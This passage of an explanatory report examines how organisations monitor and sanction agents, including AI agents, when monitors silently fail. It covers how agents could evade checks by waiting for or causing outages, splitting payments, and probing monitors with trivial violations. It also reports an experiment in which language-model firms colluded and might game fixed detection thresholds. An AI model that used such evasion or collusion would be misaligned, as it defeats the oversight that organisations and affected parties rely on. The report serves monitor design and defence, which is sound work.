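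- For lower-risk actions, it may allow the action after a time-out, but it has to log the case and pass it on for review.
- If the Oracle keeps failing, the whole system switches to a restricted mode.

Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the decision process on 15 simulated patient messages. At first, the system sent nine for review. After two updates to the Oracle and its audit data, it sent none for review, allowed nine and blocked six. They present this as evidence that the process runs, not that it is safe for medical use. The figures concern uncertain cases, so they don't measure how well the time-out rule works.

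The risk rule also fails if a broken Oracle rates everything as safe with high confidence. Malomgré and Simoens partly address this by prioritising audits of cases that the Oracle rates as safe with high confidence, because a mistake there would be the most dangerous.

A simple calculation shows where the company might draw the line. Let p be the share of payments that would break a norm, L the average loss from such a payment, and c the cost of delaying a compliant one. During an outage, holding payments is cheaper than releasing them if

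p × L > (1 − p) × c

If 2% of payments would break a norm and each delay costs 50 euros, the company should hold payments when the average loss from a violation exceeds 2,450 euros. In a department that makes 25 payments an hour, holding payments during a three-hour outage would delay about 74 compliant payments and cost about 3,700 euros. Letting every payment through would allow one or two violations.

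However, the share of violations, p, may rise during an outage if agents know that the gate fails open. An agent could delay its violations until the next outage, or cause one by flooding the gate with requests. If p rose to 20%, the company should hold payments whenever the average loss exceeds 200 euros. Agents could also split a large payment into several small ones that count as low-risk, so the gate should add up recent payments to the same supplier before it assigns a risk level.

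Logging makes a fail-open gate acceptable only if somebody checks the logged payments while there is still time to reverse them. The log also has to keep working when the gate fails, which it may not do if the gate writes it, because the same crash can stop both.

### The pressure to open the gate

A fail-closed gate holds up the company's work during every outage, while the violations it prevents are mostly invisible. A manager with 75 payments waiting has an obvious reason to switch the gate to fail-open until engineers repair it. If nobody switches it back, the next crash will let payments through unchecked without alerting anyone, even though the company's documents still describe the gate as fail-closed.

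Joshi and colleagues describe a similar drift in financial services. Companies introduce agents as cautious pilots with many confirmation steps, then relax those steps one by one. The agent ends up with wide powers but still operates under the pilot's controls. They propose writing the limit on an agent's autonomy into the policy, so that raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record.

The company could treat the fail-open setting in the same way. A switch to fail-open would need approval from somebody outside the purchasing department and would expire at the end of the day. Each unchecked payment would appear in the daily report with the verdict "unknown" until somebody compared it with the approval register.

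The company can also reduce the pressure by making refusals less disruptive. A second gate on a separate system could take over when the first one crashes, but not when the first one refuses a payment. A person could approve urgent payments by hand, provided they check the approval register themselves. If they approve all 75 payments in ten minutes without checking it, the manual route is fail-open too.

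## Sanctions and rewards when violations may go unseen

A gate cannot make an agent file an invoice, and it cannot recall a payment that went out while it was failing open. In these cases the company has to rely on sanctions, which deter a calculating agent only if it expects to be sanctioned for a violation. Whoever runs the monitor may also be tempted to report "no violations" without checking, because checking takes effort.

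### How large a sanction has to be

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment. An agent that cares only about its own gain complies if

p × S > G

where p is the chance that the organisation catches it, S is everything it then loses, and G is its gain from the violation. If the company imposes a fine and also takes back the gain, both count towards S.

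Suppose a purchasing agent can gain 1,000 euros by making an unapproved payment, and the monitor catches 90% of violations while it works. Silent failures lower the overall probability of catching a violation below 90%, because the monitor catches nothing during a failure.

| Situation | Chance of catching the agent | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never fails | 90% | 1,111 euros |
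| It is blind 2.5% of the time | 87.8% | 1,140 euros |
| It is blind 37% of the time | 56.9% | 1,758 euros |
| The agent knows that it is down | 0% | No finite sanction is enough |
| The agent knows that it is down, but a later audit would catch 20% of violations | 20% | 5,000 euros |

If a monitor is blind for more than a third of the time, the sanction needed to deter violations rises by only 58%, provided the agent can't tell when the monitor is blind. An agent that can tell will wait for a blind period, and the size of the sanction then makes no difference. The later audit restores some deterrence even though it catches only one violation in five, but it must use records that the outage did not affect, such as bank statements.

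The company also has to be able to collect the sanction. If each agent's owner leaves a deposit of 1,500 euros and the company can take nothing more, the deposit deters a violation that gains 1,000 euros only if the blind fraction stays below about 26%. During a known outage with the same audit, it deters only violations that gain less than 300 euros.

Becker's condition in this form also assumes that compliant agents never pay. If the company wrongly penalises a share f of them, an agent compares its risks with and without the violation, and the condition becomes

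(p − f) × S > G

This matters mainly for obligations such as norm 2, where a lost filing record makes an honest agent look guilty. If the company catches 90% of agents that don't file but also penalises 10% of those that do, the sanction must exceed 1,250 euros to deter an agent that would gain 1,000 euros by not filing. If filing records stop arriving, the company penalises both groups equally and agents have no financial reason to file. So a loud failure can also destroy deterrence, although complaints should soon end the failure.

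### What the agent believes about the monitor

The p that guides an agent's choice is its own estimate. The agent has to act before it learns whether anybody will catch it, so the monitor's true condition affects only what happens afterwards. With a sanction of 1,200 euros and a gain of 1,000, there are four cases:

| | Agent thinks the monitor works | Agent thinks the monitor is down |
|---|---|---|
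| Monitor works | Complies | Breaks the norm and probably pays for it |
| Monitor has silently failed | Complies, although nobody would catch it | Breaks the norm and gets away with it |

Agents are often no better than managers at detecting a silent failure, so the monitor can continue to deter violations after it fails. Telling all staff that the monitor is down would end this deterrence immediately, unless the company announced an audit at the same time.

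*Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) examines what happens when an agent's estimate of the detection rate is wrong. In its example, an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells, and a norm forbids it to stop in the middle one. An agent that stops there gains 0.5 if the organisation doesn't detect it and loses 1 if it does. Eleven agents each learned the best behaviour for a different detection rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The researchers then put all of them in a grid where the rate was 50%.

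Agents that had expected less enforcement received more sanctions than they had predicted, so they could tell that their estimate was wrong. Agents that had expected more enforcement and kept to their plan earned exactly what they had predicted, so they had no sign of their error and no reason to change the plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues add that these cautious agents could have earned more by exploiting the weaker enforcement. This doesn't seem to follow from their own figures, since parking loses 0.25 on average at an enforcement rate of 50% and yields a gain only if the rate is below about a third.

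A silent failure lowers the true rate to zero, well below that threshold, so every deterred agent now overestimates enforcement. Because it complies, it never discovers that violations now go unpunished. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an organisation could deliberately use this effect to save money, by enforcing a norm strictly when an agent joins and relaxing enforcement once the agent's estimate has settled.

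Some agents would not respond to a change in the chance of being sanctioned. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes a programming language whose agents rank their goals and the sanctions they might incur, without considering how likely they are to escape a sanction. An agent breaks a norm if a goal ranks above the sanction, as when a reviewer misses a conference deadline because of a family emergency. These agents would keep complying after the monitor had failed, and they would break a norm under a perfect monitor if a goal were important enough.

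### How agents find out

Hiding the likelihood of detection may deter agents only until they learn it. In *Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016), agents initially did not know how likely the organisation was to detect a violation or what their own actions would lead to. They learned both by trial and error. When enforcement was lax, they discovered that violations brought greater rewards. As enforcement increased, violations gradually became less attractive.

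An agent can also test the monitor, as the finance director does with seeded violations. Suppose the agent initially believes that the monitor is blind 2.5% of the time. It commits a violation worth only a few euros and waits to see whether a sanction follows.

| Trivial violations without a sanction | Agent's estimate that the monitor is down | Sanction needed to deter a gain of 1,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
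| 0 | 2.5% | 1,140 euros |
| 1 | 20% | 1,396 euros |
| 2 | 72% | 3,960 euros |
| 3 | 96% | About 29,600 euros |

The calculation assumes that a working monitor misses each violation independently and that sanctions follow promptly. If the company takes a month to respond, an agent learns little about the monitor from a week without a sanction. A fixed minimum sanction, even for trivial breaches, discourages agents from testing the monitor with small violations. They can still learn, without risking a sanction themselves, from a colleague who released 40,000 euros without approval and kept its job.

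The company's best response is to detect the monitor's failure before the agents do. With daily seeds, it should usually know within a day or so, while an agent that makes one attempt a day needs about three days to become confident that the monitor has failed. The company can also commit in advance to auditing the bank statements for every outage, so an agent that discovers the failure still runs some risk of being caught.

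Silent failure is a particular problem when agents learn from penalties that the monitor gives during training, as in the method that Soulé, Jamont and colleagues use to hold agents to MOISE+ roles. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that learning agents can't always observe their reward, for example because they first have to activate a monitoring system. If the monitor stopped and the learning program recorded each missing penalty as zero, the agent would learn that violations go unpunished, even if it had no concept of a monitor fault. The program should leave the periods when the monitor was stopped out of the training.

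### Agents that penalties do not reach

Becker's condition describes an agent that knows it is breaking a norm and cares about the consequences, but many violations don't fit that description. The agents in Wu and Gong's tests shared restricted files because they could see nothing indicating that the files were restricted, and a larger fine would not have changed that. An agent with a faulty date calculation will file its invoices late whatever the penalty.

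A fine may also have no effect on a program, because deducting money from an agent's account matters only if the agent's training or instructions make the balance influence what it does. The company can instead fine the firm that supplies the agent, which gives that firm a reason to correct the fault and test the next version more carefully. If the supplier can withdraw the agent and register it again under another name, the company needs to collect the deposit before the agent starts work.

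Raising the sanction therefore can't compensate for every missed violation. If half of the department's violations are mistakes, even a perfectly calibrated sanction won't prevent them, and the company still needs the monitor to find them so that somebody can repair the damage.

### Paying agents to check one another

Operators of monitors respond to incentives too. An operator on a flat fee earns just as much by reporting "no violations" without looking.

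Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, design a scheme that pays agents to check one another. In their example, agents post content on a website, and a norm bans content such as copyrighted images. The scheme doesn't rely on fines, because an agent could leave and return under a new identity. It uses tokens, which agents need in order to post:

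1. An agent that wants to post gives one token to another agent, which the system picks at random.
2. Agents with fewer than k tokens volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one of them.
3. If the volunteer finds a violation, the system discards the post. Another random agent, one with enough tokens, pays the volunteer a reward.

In what Alechina and colleagues call the inadvertent setting, a fixed share b of posts break the norm by accident. A volunteer earns 1/b tokens for each violation it finds. If one post in five breaks the norm, the reward is five tokens, which averages one token per check, the price of a post. The total number of tokens stays constant because agents only pay each other. If there were too many tokens, every agent could afford to post and none would volunteer, and if there were too few, agents that wanted to post could not pay.

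*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, explains why it need not be unfair for a random agent to pay the reward. Violations are accidents in this setting, so on average each agent pays as much as it would if the offender always paid.

If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, some threshold k gives an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. In this equilibrium, a volunteer checks every post and finds every violation. There is also a bad equilibrium in which nobody volunteers and every post goes up unchecked. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the organisation publish the good equilibrium and ask agents to follow it.

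#### When agents break the norm on purpose

In the strategic setting, an agent gains κ > 1 from a bad post and 1 from a good post. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in this setting has perfect enforcement. If volunteers caught every bad post, no agent would submit one. Volunteers would then have nothing to find and would stop making the effort to look, so agents would again gain more from bad posts than from good ones.

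They therefore aim for a small but positive rate of bad submissions, β*. The organisation waits until the agent has submitted a post before deciding whether to have it checked, and orders a check with probability 1 − 1/κ. If a bad post is worth 2, the organisation has half of all posts checked. A bad post then earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it earns 1 on average, the same as a good post.

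Agents that are indifferent could submit any number of bad posts, so the organisation adjusts the checks to the rate β that it observes:

probability of a check = 1 − β* / (β × κ)

When agents submit more bad posts than the target, checks become more frequent and bad posts stop being worthwhile. When they submit fewer, checks become rarer. A volunteer that finds a bad post earns 1/β* tokens, so with a target of 1% it earns 100. If κ is 2, half of the bad submissions still get through, so about one published post in 200 breaks the norm. The designer can choose a lower target, but must then offer a larger reward for each discovery.

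Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to test whether tokens would keep circulating as their theory predicts. They used two tokens per agent, a threshold of five, and a 20% chance that a post was bad. With 1,000 agents, the token distribution stayed very close to the prediction over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far, which they think may still be tolerable. Starting from the most unequal distribution possible, the system took about five rounds per agent to settle. When five agents each paid one token for a discovery, instead of one agent paying all five, the system settled into a different distribution, with more agents holding no tokens, but it remained stable.

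These simulations concern the supply of tokens. Their agents followed a fixed threshold, and the model assumes that volunteers always recognise a bad post when they check it. The scheme also covers only norms that forbid a single action. The purchasing department could use it for norm 1, with agents checking each other's payments before release, but not for norm 2.

### Rewarding a monitor for passing secret tests

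Paying for discoveries works poorly when agents rarely break the norm, because an honest operator then goes unpaid for long periods. Rahman (2010) proposes a different contract in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, a draft of an article published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, but only Bob knows whether he does it. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob will report mismatches without checking. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to check.

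In Rahman's solution, Ann takes money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. She pays him only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The general version has an owner, a worker and a monitor, and the owner sometimes secretly asks the worker not to work. Suppose that checking costs the monitor 1 and the owner makes this request one time in ten. The owner pays 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a correct report of work and 1/0.1, or 10, for a correct report of shirking. A monitor that checks earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which leaves 1 after its costs. A monitor that never checks and always reports work earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 and has no costs. The two options are equal, so slightly higher payments make checking the better choice.

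The payment for a correct report of shirking has to grow as the requests become rarer, reaching 100 at one request in a hundred. Rahman shows that the owner can get arbitrarily close to an outcome in which the worker always works and the monitor hardly ever has to check, but only with arbitrarily large payments.

Organisations already use tests of this kind. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. The test can also be harmless. Rahman notes that the owner could ask the worker for a signal such as changing the colour of his socks, and the purchasing department's transfers between its own accounts do no harm either.

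A company that copied the contract should also pay the monitor for reporting any unplanned violation that an investigation confirms. Under Rahman's contract, if the worker shirks without being asked to and the monitor reports it truthfully, the monitor earns nothing because the report doesn't match the instruction. This never happens in Rahman's model, where the worker always follows the owner's instructions, but purchasing agents don't always follow theirs.

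The contract also fails if the worker tells the monitor about the request, since both can then avoid their work and still collect their pay. Rahman argues that they have no positive reason to share the information, so keeping quiet remains an equilibrium. This offers little reassurance if the same supplier provides both the purchasing agents and the monitor. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) analyses chains in which each guardian monitors the next and has no ethical motives. Monitoring is impossible in these chains if rewards and penalties are limited and neighbours can bargain away punishments.

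The company also cannot judge an operator by the number of offenders it catches. An operator that checks half of all payments when 20 break the norm catches about ten, and so does one that checks a tenth when 100 break it. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, analyse an authority that sees only this count. When several levels of monitoring effort lead to the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest. Buechel and Muehlheusser also find that a higher expected punishment can deter fewer offenders, because it lowers the maximum monitoring effort that the authority can induce.

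### Monitors that are broken, not lazy

All these payments affect an operator's willingness to check. They cannot make a failed data feed deliver records, and the operator of a silently failed monitor may already be willing to check and believe that the monitor works.

| How the company pays the operator | Lazy operator | Willing operator with a broken monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Earns the full fee | Earns the full fee |
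| Reward for each proven violation | Loses the rewards | Loses the rewards, but may think that agents are complying |
| Payment only if reports match secret tests | Loses the payment for each planted violation | Loses the same payment, and learns that something is wrong |

Rahman's contract is the most robust because the owner knows the right answer to each test. Each missed test reveals a possible fault, whatever its cause, and the operator has a financial reason to look for it. In the example above, if an operator keeps spending 1 on a broken monitor, its pay drops from 2 to 1. The contract still has the same limits as any other method that uses seeded violations.

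The token scheme does worse, at least as published. Suppose the target is 1% and a bad post is worth 2, and an update to a shared checking tool makes every volunteer miss half of the violations. Bad posts still make up 1% of submissions, but the organisation observes a rate of only 0.5%. The formula then gives a check probability of 1 − 0.01/(0.005 × 2), which is zero. The organisation stops checking because it mistakes the fault for good behaviour, and it then collects no new data that could correct the mistake. This calculation isn't in the paper. Alechina and colleagues say they could easily allow for some chance of missing a violation, but the designer would have to know that chance.

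A single broken volunteer never earns a reward, so it tends to have fewer tokens than the others and to fall below the threshold more often. It therefore volunteers more often, and the random draw picks it more often than a working one. The organisation could limit this by planting bad posts and excluding any agent that repeatedly passes them.

The first fault is an instance of a wider problem with using past violations to decide where to look. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) study a principal that bases its monitoring on records of past infractions, when that monitoring also determines which infractions it records later. They find that the historical data have no value if the principal is myopic. An organisation that adjusts its checks to what it finds should keep a minimum number of random checks, however good its recent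 results are.

### Language models under monitored sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether sanctions change the behaviour of language models in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could sell the same two products. The models saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes from round to round, but could not message each other. They could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product.

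The experiment compared three regimes:

- Under no rules, the prompt only told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- Under a written prohibition, the prompt also banned collusion and market division and warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored. No penalties followed.
- Under monitored sanctions, a program with fixed thresholds looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, such as high concentration or two firms changing output in step. A second program issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's, with advice on how to recover.

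The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, making six pairings. Each regime had 15 runs per pairing, or 90 in total. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the level expected from competing firms.

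| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

In this market, sanctions lowered the mean collusion grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 against 2.93).

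The penalties alone may not explain the difference. Firms in the third regime also received a status report and specific advice every round, and no group received these without the fines. The grades are also based on specialisation and concentration, which the detection program monitors too, so a firm could have learned to stay just below the thresholds while keeping prices high by other means. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

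They explain the effect with a version of Becker's condition, in which the chance of a sanction times its size must at least equal the extra profit from collusion. But they report no run in which the detection program failed. They set it to avoid false alarms, which meant missing some collusion in early rounds, and it had the public market data throughout. The results therefore support sanctions backed by a working monitor, but don't show how long the effect would last after the monitor had silently stopped.

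It might not last long, judging by other figures from the experiment. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one of these. Firms sanctioned this often would have had frequent chances to notice if sanctions had stopped, and the notices would have shown their status as clear every round. The experimenters could easily test this directly by switching off the detection program halfway through, leaving the notices in place, and counting the rounds until the firms divided the market again.
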